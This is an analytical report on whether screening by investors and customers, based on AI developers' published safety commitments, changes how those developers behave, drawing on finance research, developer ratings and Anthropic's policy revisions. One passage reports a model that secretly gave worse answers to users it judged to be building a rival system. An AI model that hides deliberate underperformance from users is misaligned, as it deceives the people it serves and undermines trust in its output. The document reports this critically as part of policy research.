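# Whether screening by investors and buyers changes how AI developers behave

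## What screening is, and how changing conduct differs from choosing firms

Screening means applying a fixed rule to decide which firms to fund or buy from. A pension fund that refuses to hold tobacco shares is screening, and so is a city council that buys uniforms only from suppliers with a clean labour record. The practice is old. *Can Sustainable Investing Save the World?* (Kölbel, Heeb and colleagues, 2020) mentions Quakers who withdrew their money to avoid supporting the slave trade, and colleges that sold shares to challenge apartheid in South Africa.

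OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers of the most capable AI systems have published safety commitments covering how they will test their models, what safeguards they will apply, what they will disclose and, in some cases, when they would pause. Investors and customers can use these commitments to screen developers, refusing money or business to those whose commitments are weak or who break them. A developer that is refused might change its behavior, or it might carry on as before with other investors and customers.

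### Who screens, and by what rule

The investor network PRI (Principles for Responsible Investment) and two other industry bodies have agreed to define screening as using criteria written down in advance to decide whether each investment is allowed. Each holding must meet the criteria on its own, so a fund cannot offset a bad firm with a very good one. A manager who merely "takes safety into account", without consistently applying a defined criterion, would not be screening under PRI's definition.

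The simplest form of screening is exclusion, a refusal to hold, fund or buy from a firm. Divestment is exclusion by selling shares one already owns. In best-in-class screening, an investor compares firms with others in their industry and keeps those above a threshold, which under PRI's guidance must be higher than the median or the average. A lender or venture investor can also make funding conditional on the firm doing certain things. Buyers can set a purchasing condition, which either bars a supplier that fails it or lowers that supplier's score in the competition for the contract.

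Many kinds of investors and buyers screen, including pension funds, state wealth funds, funds sold to the public as ethical, banks deciding on loans, venture investors, public agencies running tenders, and ordinary companies choosing software. Nobody has a good count of all this. The best recent figures for investment funds come from the *Global Sustainable Investment Review 2024* (2025), published by GSIA, an alliance of sustainable-investment associations. At the end of 2024, funds with $16.7 trillion in assets, 27% of the fund market in the regions covered, disclosed at least one "responsible or sustainable" approach in their legal documents. Of those assets, 74% were in funds that use exclusions, 19% in funds that use best-in-class screening, and 89% in funds that use engagement, which means staying on as a shareholder and pressing for change through talks, proposals and votes. These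 figures count only what funds disclose, which depends heavily on local law. In Japan, 1.5% of fund assets carry such a disclosure, but investors surveyed there said they apply these approaches to 64% of the assets the survey covered.

Norway's state oil fund is the best-known single screener. An independent ethics council examines companies and recommends exclusions, and the central bank makes the final decision. The exclusion list had 206 companies in March 2026, according to El País' *Un faro moral entre tiburones financieros* (2026).

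### Choosing better firms and making firms better

Suppose a fund holds shares in four AI developers, and an outside body scores each developer's safety practice out of 100. (All the numbers are invented.) Developers A, B, C and D score 80, 60, 40 and 20, so the fund's average is 50. The manager adopts a screen with a pass mark of 50, sells C and D, and buys E and F, which score 75 and 65. The fund's average rises to 70. The manager can truthfully report this increase, but other investors now own the shares in C and D, and all six developers test and release their models exactly as before. The average across the six is still 56.7.

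The 20-point rise is a selection effect, because the screened group looks better only as a result of the manager choosing better firms. No firm changed. Now suppose that C responds to the sale by testing its models more thoroughly, and its score rises to 60. The average across all six firms also rises to 60, and that gain is a treatment effect, a change in a firm's behaviour caused by the screen. A study of the fund's portfolio would miss this change because the fund no longer holds C.

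Kölbel and colleagues build the same distinction into their definition of investor impact, which is the change that investors cause in a company's effect on the world. The definition requires a baseline, a defined thing to measure, and a change that would not have happened anyway. They say investors can cause such a change in two ways. Their example is a solar manufacturer that sells 10,000 panels a year, each saving three tons of carbon over its life. An investor whose money lets it make 10% more panels adds 3,000 tons of savings. An investor who persuades it to recycle old panels, raising the saving per panel by 10%, adds the same amount.

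In AI, screening that works in the first way could shrink a careless developer without making it more careful. That would matter only if the developer needed the screeners' money to grow.

### When a firm changes

A firm that fails a screen can change its conduct, find other funding or customers, or ignore the screen. It can also change its documents or labels so that it passes while its conduct stays the same, which is paper compliance.

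Ola Mestad, who sat on the Norwegian ethics council for ten years, told El País that the council had found serious human-rights violations in Walmart's supply chains on three continents and had asked the company for an explanation, but received no reply. In 2006 the Norwegian fund announced that it was selling its shares, and Walmart's executives learned of it from the front page of the *Wall Street Journal*. They called the Norwegian ambassador and asked to see the minister. Exclusion can therefore get the attention of a very large company's top executives, but their reaction doesn't show that Walmart changed its supply chains.

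As a rule of thumb, a firm changes its conduct when the expected loss from failing the screen exceeds the cost of passing it. Four quantities are enough to work this out when customers apply the screen. The values below are invented for an imaginary developer whose customers demand independent testing before each release.

| Quantity | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| B | Yearly profit from the customers who apply the screen | $40 million |
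| p | Probability that they really leave if the developer fails | 0.5 |
| u | Share of the lost profit that the developer cannot replace elsewhere | 0.6 |
| C | Yearly cost of passing by changing conduct, minus any benefit the change brings the developer | $20 million |

The expected loss is p × B × u, or 0.5 × 40 × 0.6 = $12 million. Passing the screen costs $20 million, so the developer does not change. If customers become more likely to follow through on refusing, and p rises to 0.9, the loss is $21.6 million and the testing is worth paying for. It is also worth paying for if p stays at 0.5 but twice as much business joins the screen, which raises the loss to $24 million. For an investor's screen, the loss is the extra return the developer must offer to raise the same money elsewhere, multiplied by the chance that the investor really refuses. If C, the cost of passing, is below zero, the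 developer had reason to change anyway, so the change should not be attributed to the screen.

This leaves out paper compliance, which is often the cheapest way to pass. Suppose a developer can produce a well-written testing policy, with no extra testing behind it, for $1 million, and customers see through it 30% of the time. Even with the resolute customers, the expected cost of paper compliance is $1 million + 0.3 × $21.6 million, or about $7.5 million, compared with $20 million for real testing, so the developer writes the policy. Customers would have to detect the missing testing about 88% of the time before real testing became cheaper. Raising the stakes without checking conduct therefore mostly gives developers more reason to write a convincing policy.

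Kölbel and colleagues use similar reasoning to advise investors to screen on a few specific practices, announce them clearly, choose ones that firms can adopt at reasonable cost, and act in a large coalition. In one theoretical model they cite, at least a fifth of all investors must apply the same screen before a firm will accept a reform costing 5% of its yearly cash flow, though they warn that such estimates depend on simplified assumptions. The advice is sound, but the cheap reforms may not be the ones that matter most for safety.

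The probability p also deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because excluding a firm hurts the screener too. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the work of its sovereign wealth fund's ethics council. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg said the council had been about to look at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet over their work for the Israeli government, and that the existing rules might have forced the fund to sell its shares in them, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules* (2025). The seven largest American technology companies made up more than 15% of the fund's shareholdings, and the United States had already complained when the fund sold its shares in the bulldozer maker Caterpillar. The fund made no ethics-based divestments in the following year, as MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules* reported in October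 2026. The dispute was not about AI safety, but it involved three of the world's largest technology companies, and the screener changed its rules before any of them had to change anything.

### What would count as evidence

Suppose a group of investors adopts a safety screen, and the developers they invest in then improve by ten points on some measure. That alone is weak evidence that the screen worked, since the whole industry may have been improving. Measuring the screen's effect first requires a comparison group of similar developers outside the screen. If those developers improved by eight points over the same period, the screen accounts for at most two of the ten points.

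Even the two points may not be an effect of screening, because investors do not pick firms at random. A fund that is good at spotting well-run companies will buy ones that were about to improve anyway. To rule this out, a researcher needs an event that strengthens or weakens screening for reasons unconnected with the firms themselves.

A study of whether screening changes conduct also has to measure something other than what the firm reports about itself. A firm can write new policies and reports without changing what it does, and a careless study would count those documents as success. Emissions, injuries and outsiders' test results are harder to change by rewriting a document.

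Studies that meet all three requirements are rare. In 2020 Kölbel and colleagues found some evidence that screening moves share and bond prices. They also found models predicting that firms would respond, but no empirical work that linked investors' screening to changes in what firms do.

### A test on ethical funds

*Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?*, a 2023 *Review of Finance* article by Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues, is the closest thing to a model study. It examines what happened to American firms between 2010 and 2019 when ethical funds owned more of them. It counts a mutual fund as ethical if the fund describes itself as socially responsible or belongs to the sector's American trade association. In 2019 there were 602 such funds, with about $240 billion between them. All 134 funds whose documents the researchers read claimed to pick firms with good environmental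 and social conduct, and 81% also claimed to press firms to improve.

The authors measured eighteen outcomes. Seven were environmental: total pollution, pollution released into air, water and land separately, two measures of steps taken to cut pollution, and exposure to climate change as judged from executives' calls with investors. The other eleven covered employees and boards: seven employee ratings from the website Glassdoor, two counts of serious workplace injuries, and the shares of women and of non-white directors on the board. Most of the data came from regulators' records or from employees. The authors preferred these data to the scores sold by rating agencies because agencies often disagree about the same firm and some have revised their past data.

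The study found strong evidence of selection, meaning that ethical funds tended to own firms that already behaved better. When ethical funds' stake in a firm was one standard deviation larger (0.66% of the firm's market value), its emissions per dollar of sales were 65 log points lower, or roughly half as high. Such firms also had fewer injuries that put workers in hospital and slightly more women on the board. The evidence on employee satisfaction was weaker. However, ethical funds did not favour firms that had recently improved.

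The study used star ratings as the outside shock. The research company Morningstar gives each fund one to five stars based on its past returns, adjusted for risk, compared with funds of the same type. Two funds with nearly identical records can fall on opposite sides of a cut-off, and investors respond to the stars. The study matched each ethical fund with up to three ordinary funds of the same type, with similar size and almost the same returns, but one star fewer. The extra star left the ethical funds with 22.9% more assets than their matches. Since these funds tend to spread new money across the shares they already hold, the study could calculate how much additional ethical ownership each firm should receive for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. It then compared firms that got the extra ownership with firms that did not, before and after the shock.

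None of the eighteen outcomes changed significantly after correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, eighteen independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 60% chance of producing at least one false positive. The share of women on boards rose by 0.4 percentage points, which was significant on its own (p = 0.004) but not after correction (p = 0.387). Estimated emissions went up slightly, if anything. There was also no detectable effect on the main outcomes two or three years later, and funds that promised to press for change did no better than funds that made no such promise. Extra ethical ownership did not lead to more shareholder proposals on environmental or social matters.

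Macciocchi offered some reasons in a blog post of the same title about an earlier draft. Clients are content when their money is invested in green companies, and holding such companies attracts more clients, so a fund manager gains little from the slow work of changing a bad one. He also said that the funds may not be trying hard enough, and pointed to Engine No. 1, an investment firm that influenced Exxon's environmental conduct with a very small stake.

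The result makes it hard to believe that ethical funds caused the good behaviour of the firms they held, or that their promises of impact meant much. The main reason for caution in applying it beyond those funds is the small size of the shock. Ethical funds owned on average 0.27% of a firm, and a 22.9% increase in that is about 0.06% of the firm's market value, even if every ethical fund holding it had received the boost. The paper responds to concerns about statistical power by noting that its test could have detected an 18% change in emissions, well below the 65 log points in the selection result. But the 18% is per standard deviation of the ownership change that the stars produced, while the 65 log points are per standard deviation of ownership itself. An 18% fall in emissions would be a very large response to an ownership change of a few hundredths of a percent. In terms of the condition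 above, the expected loss in this setting was close to zero, which fits the lack of response from firms.

Another limitation is that the new money went to companies that ethical funds already held, which were mostly well behaved. Excluded firms, like developer C in the invented example, have the strongest reason to reform. If some of them improved their conduct in the hope of being included, this design would have placed them in the comparison group and made the funds look less effective than they were.

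The funds also each applied their own criteria and bought existing shares from other investors. Their position differs from that of a government that buys a tenth of what a firm sells, or a venture investor who writes a condition into the contract before the firm has the money. Heath and colleagues did not test either case.

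## AI developers' published safety commitments as screening criteria

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These were the first large set of safety promises that investors and buyers could use to screen AI developers. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

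The signatories promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Other commitments were to reward outsiders for finding flaws, help people recognise AI-made content, report publicly on what their models can do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, criticise much of the wording as vague and point out that nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies complied.

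Sixteen companies made a more specific promise at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more have joined since. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each agreed to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that states which safeguards the developer will apply to models with dangerous capabilities. A typical clause covers a model that could help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. The developer promises that before releasing such a model, it will block requests for that kind of help and protect the model's weights from theft. In many frameworks, the developer also promises to withhold the model if it cannot do this.

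*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve developers with published safety frameworks as of December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models and some form of oversight. Nine define capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give them for halting development. A slightly older METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names signatories that had not published a framework, among them Mistral, Minimax, 01.AI and Zhipu (now Z.ai).

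### What an outsider can check

These promises differ greatly in how far an outsider could verify them.

| Promise | Example | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| To publish something | Reporting a model's limitations | Whether the document appeared, and when |
| To do something in-house | Watching for employees who might steal model weights | What the developer chooses to disclose, unless it lets inspectors in |
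| To stop under a condition | Halting development if safeguards fall short | Whether the developer stopped, but often not whether it should have |
| To make an effort | Empowering trust and safety teams | Very little |

Publication is the easiest criterion for a screener to check, but also the easiest for a developer to meet without changing its practices. Security and willingness to stop work matter more in a crisis, but a screener mostly has to take the developer's word for them. Of the eight White House commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish evidence.

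### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues nevertheless tried to find out how well the sixteen signatories had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken verbatim from the text. The commitment on societal risk, for example, became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, takes steps on privacy, and takes steps to protect children. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, they searched the company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a 1 if they found enough evidence and a 0 if they did not. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

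The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six highest scorers, all at 60% or above, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher.

Companies scored lowest by far on protection of model weights, averaging 17%. The study's three indicators for this area covered cybersecurity practices for weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Eleven companies scored zero in this area: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

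A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company broke a promise. A company may have good reason to keep quiet about its defences against theft, and some of the eleven hardly develop models at all. A screen built on these scores would therefore reward disclosure. A developer could go from 0% to 100% on weight security by describing practices it had followed for years, without changing its conduct.

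The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed developers' behavior. The large developers that signed first may already have had more safety staff and better documentation. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, within six months of making a commitment, what they have done to meet it, partly so that outsiders can tell which actions the companies would not have taken without it.

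### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades developers twice a year on a broader set of practices. For the Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, benchmark results and a survey that five of the companies answered. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of systems far more capable than today's), governance, and information sharing. Seven outside reviewers then graded each company in each area, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades.

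| Developer | Overall grade, Winter 2025 | Overall grade, Summer 2026 | Score, Summer 2026 (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety framework | Framework published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
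| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | No |

Existential safety was the weakest area, where Anthropic and OpenAI led with a D+ and six companies failed.

The reviewers were Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, Robert Trager of Oxford, Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Yi Zeng of Renmin University, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth campaign group Encode. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of them have long been seriously worried about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers of open-weight models, whose customers can add their own safeguards.

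A buyer who shares the panel's worries may not mind its leanings, but a public fund that has to justify an exclusion would have more trouble relying on the grades, because the reviewers chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Some of the indicators are also odd measures of safety, such as whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to specified dangers. Some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. METR's December 2025 count listed all four among the developers with conditions for halting both release and development, so a screener who relied on it would have had outdated information within months. Several companies have also reversed earlier bans on military uses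 of their models. The Future of Life Institute concludes that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what companies do.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the index was already influencing internal discussions at the companies, and cited the growing number that answer the survey. Answering a survey takes very little effort, so the rising response is weak evidence that the index changes how companies behave.

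### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case of a developer rewriting a promise. Anthropic published the policy, the first frontier safety framework, in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. According to the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities advanced faster than safeguards.

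The pledge always allowed exceptions, though. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, says that in 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, widened this to any case in which another developer was passing one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still took the pledge to be binding. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic's plans to go public, mentions a longtime critic who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast".

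Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the pledge. It separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. On its own, Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they are now, and to publish a Risk Report every three to six months assessing the danger its models pose. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it explicitly does not treat as hard commitments. The old policy committed Anthropic to eventually having security good enough to stop state-backed thieves from taking model weights, but the new one makes this a recommendation to the industry.

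Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it clearly leads the field with a "highly capable" model, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will hold back until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. In version 3.0, a highly capable model was one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. A screener would struggle to tell whether either situation had arisen, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell.

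The company's central argument for the change is that if one developer pauses while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds had been much harder to measure than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it ended. It also said that governments had turned towards competitiveness and that some of the safeguards required at higher levels were beyond any single company. Anthropic says it could have defined those levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

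The company also spoke publicly of competitive pressure. Firstpost reports that the company's statement to Business Insider cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Futurism, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone".

According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe that it broke its commitments, and some now consider such promises from any developer worthless. Williams and Freund were also critical at first. They argue that the old pledge made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that a Risk Report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but justifies the release would not cause the same outcry. They also worry that other developers will weaken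 their own commitments without adopting the new reports, and they object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They say Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation if collective action is the problem.

They still came to a more favourable view. Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and they doubted that it would ever have paused under the old policy, because it would have had a strong incentive to use the exit and to argue that its models added little to the risk from other developers' models. They therefore preferred an openly stated limit to a promise the company would not keep.

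That is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's decision, but it doesn't help screeners. Those who had given Anthropic credit for the pledge were relying on a promise that even sympathetic experts did not expect it to keep. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* mentions a prediction market on whether Anthropic would ever pause, in which the estimated probability fell from roughly a third to about 2% as the company revised its policy.

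After February, Anthropic had issued four more versions by 8 July 2026, strengthening some commitments and weakening others. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company says it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations its formal commitments do not cover. Since April, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company has been able to request outside review of the Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. But while Anthropic promised in version 3.0 to show the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, in version 3.4 it guarantees only that at least 200 employees will see them. Anthropic also redefined the "highly capable" threshold twice, in April and July. The board approves such changes after consulting the trust, and the policy gives investors and customers no vote on them.

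### Whether investors or customers reacted

Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in the same month that it dropped the pledge, and another $65 billion at $965 billion in late May. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, which gives these figures, reviews the company's customers, cloud suppliers and investors and mentions none that left or cut back because of the change. SaferAI, an organisation that grades how developers manage risk, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 because the company had replaced measurable thresholds with vaguer ones, and to 1.7 a year later. The essay finds no sign that any investor took these downgrades into account, and argues that none had reason to, since no contract depended on the score.

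There is no visible sign that dropping the pledge cost Anthropic any money, but the evidence is not conclusive. The essay is one commentator's argument, and investors may have complained in private. Anthropic's value rose, but its very fast revenue growth could have hidden a penalty for dropping the pledge. Some investors may even have welcomed the change, since a company that has promised to stop under certain conditions is a riskier investment than one that has not.

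The timing also shows a weakness of screening at the moment of funding. An investor who buys new shares because of a promise pays once, and the developer keeps the money even if it later drops the promise. After that, the investor can only threaten not to join the next round, which has little effect when other investors are eager to take part. A customer who pays every month can leave more easily than an investor who has already paid.

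Anthropic did change course quickly after criticism of another published document. On 9 June 2026 it released a model called Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page description of its testing. Researchers found a passage in it saying that the model would secretly give worse answers when it judged that someone was using it to build a rival system. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, about a day later, after public criticism, Anthropic made the restriction visible to users and apologised. Disclosure therefore changed the product, but the pressure came from public objections and involved no screening. The change also required little of Anthropic, which kept the restriction itself.

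### What the law now requires

The law now requires some developers to publish frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires each large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer defines the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, as Williams and Freund note. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish a framework, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

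In the European Union, a code of practice spells out what the AI Act requires of developers of general-purpose models. Developers that sign it must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their models have not yet reached, and write safety and security reports.

These rules make the existence of a framework a poor criterion. All five American companies among the nine developers in the AI Safety Index would meet it, from Anthropic with a C+ to xAI with an F. The reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release. Z.ai and Alibaba would fail the criterion, although both scored higher than xAI overall. It would not help an investor choose among the large American developers. An investor who adopted it today and saw every large developer pass might also take credit for something the law had already made compulsory.

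The Californian duty to comply is more useful, because breaking a published framework can now mean breaking the law. But a screener has to know which document the duty applies to, and Anthropic has two. According to its Transparency Hub, the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, is its framework for SB 53, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, none of which has a separate threshold in the voluntary policy. But the conditional promises to delay described above come from the voluntary policy, which Anthropic can amend, as it did in February.

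### Whether the ratings agree

A screener could use someone's judgement of a framework's quality instead of checking only that the framework exists. Such judgements often conflict in other industries, but there are too few ratings of AI developers to calculate a meaningful correlation. Only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta appear in both the White House study and the AI Safety Index. Both groups of raters put all four in the upper part of their lists, but Wang and colleagues rank OpenAI first and the Future of Life Institute ranks Anthropic first.

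The difference would matter most for Meta, which scored at least 60% in the White House study, well above the average, but got a D+ in the index. A fund that accepted companies with above-average scores in the study would hold Meta, while one that required a C in the index would exclude it. Both ratings could be right. Wang and colleagues measured how much companies had disclosed by the end of 2024 about promises made in 2023 and 2024, whereas the institute's reviewers judged practices up to June 2026 against their own standard of adequacy.

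Raters also differ in how they respond when a developer weakens a promise. SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score from the "moderate" band to "weak" within a week of the October 2024 revision. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised the much larger change of February 2026 and recommended that Anthropic reverse it, yet the company's overall grade stayed at C+ and its framework still received the highest grade of the nine. The reviewers may have given Anthropic credit for the new Risk Reports, or marked it down by less than a full grade. A fund that required an overall grade of at least C would have held only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after both the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions.

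## Withholding capital: theory and evidence from other industries

When a fund sells its shares in a firm, another investor buys them and the firm loses no money. Divestment can therefore change the firm's conduct only indirectly, either because the new owners behave differently from the old ones or because the share price falls.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, expect a change of owners to do little to improve a firm's conduct. Investors who sell because of that conduct probably care more about it than the buyers do, so the sale is more likely to reduce the pressure on managers than to increase it. Most of the theory therefore concerns how selling affects the share price.

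### From a lower share price to a change in conduct

When some investors exclude a firm, fewer are willing to hold its shares, and those who remain will hold more only at a lower price, which raises the firm's cost of capital. Suppose investors expect a firm to pay its shareholders $8 million a year forever. If they value the firm at $100 million, they require a return of 8%. If they value it at only $80 million, they require 10%, and a new project that would earn 9% is no longer worth financing with new shares. The firm then grows more slowly, or it changes its conduct to win back the investors who excluded it.

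Each step can fail. Other investors may be happy to buy at a tiny discount, in which case nothing further happens. The cost of new capital hardly affects a firm that pays for its projects out of profits. A firm that is affected may cancel its cleanest projects and keep its dirtiest. Even a firm that wants to reform may have no way to satisfy the investors who exclude it. Gosling (2021) argues in *Does divestment work?* that an oil company can't stop being an oil company, so a fund that excludes the whole industry gives it no reason to improve. A fund can give the laggards a reason to improve by staying in the industry and favouring the cleaner companies.

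Gosling also describes a route that doesn't depend on the cost of capital. Executives often own shares in their firm, so a lower share price makes them poorer even if the firm never needs to raise money. He thinks divestment is more likely to improve conduct this way, though it also depends on executives having a practical way to bring investors back.

### How many investors have to refuse

*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) sets out the classic model of exclusion, which is based on risk sharing. The more people hold a firm's shares, the less of its risk each of them bears. When green investors refuse to hold a polluter's shares, the other investors have to bear all of its risk, so they demand a lower share price.

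An invented example shows the size of the effect. Twenty equally wealthy investors share a firm that they expect to be worth $100 million next year. Because the outcome is uncertain, they will pay only $95 million today. The example ignores interest, so the $5 million gap is purely their reward for bearing risk. Now four of the twenty refuse to hold the firm. The risk borne by each of the other sixteen rises by a quarter. In standard models, the reward they demand rises in proportion, to $6.25 million, and the firm's value falls to $93.75 million. If cleaning up would satisfy the four, the firm would regain $1.25 million in value, so it will reform if doing so costs less than that. The gain from reform grows faster than the number of excluders. It would be only about $0.56 million with two excluders and $5 million with ten.

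Using values they considered realistic, Heinkel and colleagues calculated that green investors would have to make up more than 20% of the market before any polluting firm reformed. Kölbel and colleagues pass this one-fifth threshold on to investors. According to the evidence available in 2001, green investors' actual share was 10% or less.

Even that threshold may be too optimistic, because the sixteen investors in the example cannot offset the extra risk. In practice, an investor who buys more oil shares can sell some shares in other companies whose prices tend to move with them, and may end up bearing hardly any more risk than before. A very small discount is then enough to tempt such an investor.

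### A formula for the effect of exclusion

Berk and van Binsbergen built this possibility into their model. It covers a single period and divides shares into clean and "dirty" ones, which excluders refuse to hold. Every investor chooses the portfolio with the highest expected return after subtracting a penalty for risk, which equals a constant k times the variance of the portfolio's return. In a 2023 presentation of the paper, Berk and van Binsbergen give the gap between the returns that dirty and clean firms must offer as

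ΔR = 2kσ² × [ (β_D − β_E) + V_D × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²) × σ_D²/σ² ]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main calculation |
|---|---|---|
| ΔR | Return on dirty shares minus return on clean shares | Result |
| k | Investors' dislike of risk | Set so that 2kσ² = 6% |
| σ² | Variance of the whole market's return | See above |
| β_D, β_E | How strongly dirty and clean shares move with the market | Cancel out, approximately |
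| V_D | Dirty firms' share of total market value | 27% |
| γ | Share of wealth owned by investors who exclude | 2% |
| ρ | Correlation between the returns on dirty and clean shares | 0.93 |
| σ_D² | Variance of the return on dirty shares | About equal to σ² |

The quantity 2kσ² is the market risk premium (MRP), the extra return that investors demand for holding shares in place of a safe asset. The β terms give the ordinary reward for market risk, which would exist without any excluders. Subtracting the gap in a world without excluders, written ΔR*, leaves the effect of exclusion:

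ΔR − ΔR* ≈ MRP × V_D × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

The fraction γ/(1 − γ) is the excluders' wealth divided by that of all other investors, who must take over the shares the excluders don't want. The last term, 1 − ρ², is the part of the dirty shares' risk that investors cannot offset with clean ones. When the correlation ρ is 0.93, this term is only about 13%, which is why the final number is so low.

Berk and van Binsbergen treat American companies as clean if they are in FTSE4Good and as dirty if they are only in the corresponding general index. FTSE4Good is a stock index of firms with good environmental and social ratings. They set γ at 2%, the proportion of mutual fund money in ethical funds. The result is 0.44 basis points, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. The table shows the same calculation for larger groups of excluders. The results for 2% and 33% are theirs, and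 the other two come from applying their formula.

| Share of wealth that excludes (γ) | γ/(1 − γ) | Effect on the gap in cost of capital | Yearly cost on $1 billion of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.44 basis points | $44,000 |
| 33% | 0.49 | 10.6 basis points | $1.06 million |
| 60% | 1.5 | About 33 basis points | $3.3 million |
| 82% | 4.6 | About 100 basis points | $10 million |

The last column overstates the burden on the dirty firm because it assigns the whole gap to that firm, when some of the gap comes from cheaper capital for clean firms. The 33% comes from groups that promote ethical investing. Berk said in Stanford GSB's *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies* that one of them, the US SIF Foundation, almost certainly overestimates the number of ethical investors. Even if a majority of investors excluded dirty firms, the gap would rise by about a third of a percentage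 point. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that more than 80% of the market would have to exclude dirty firms to have a significant effect.

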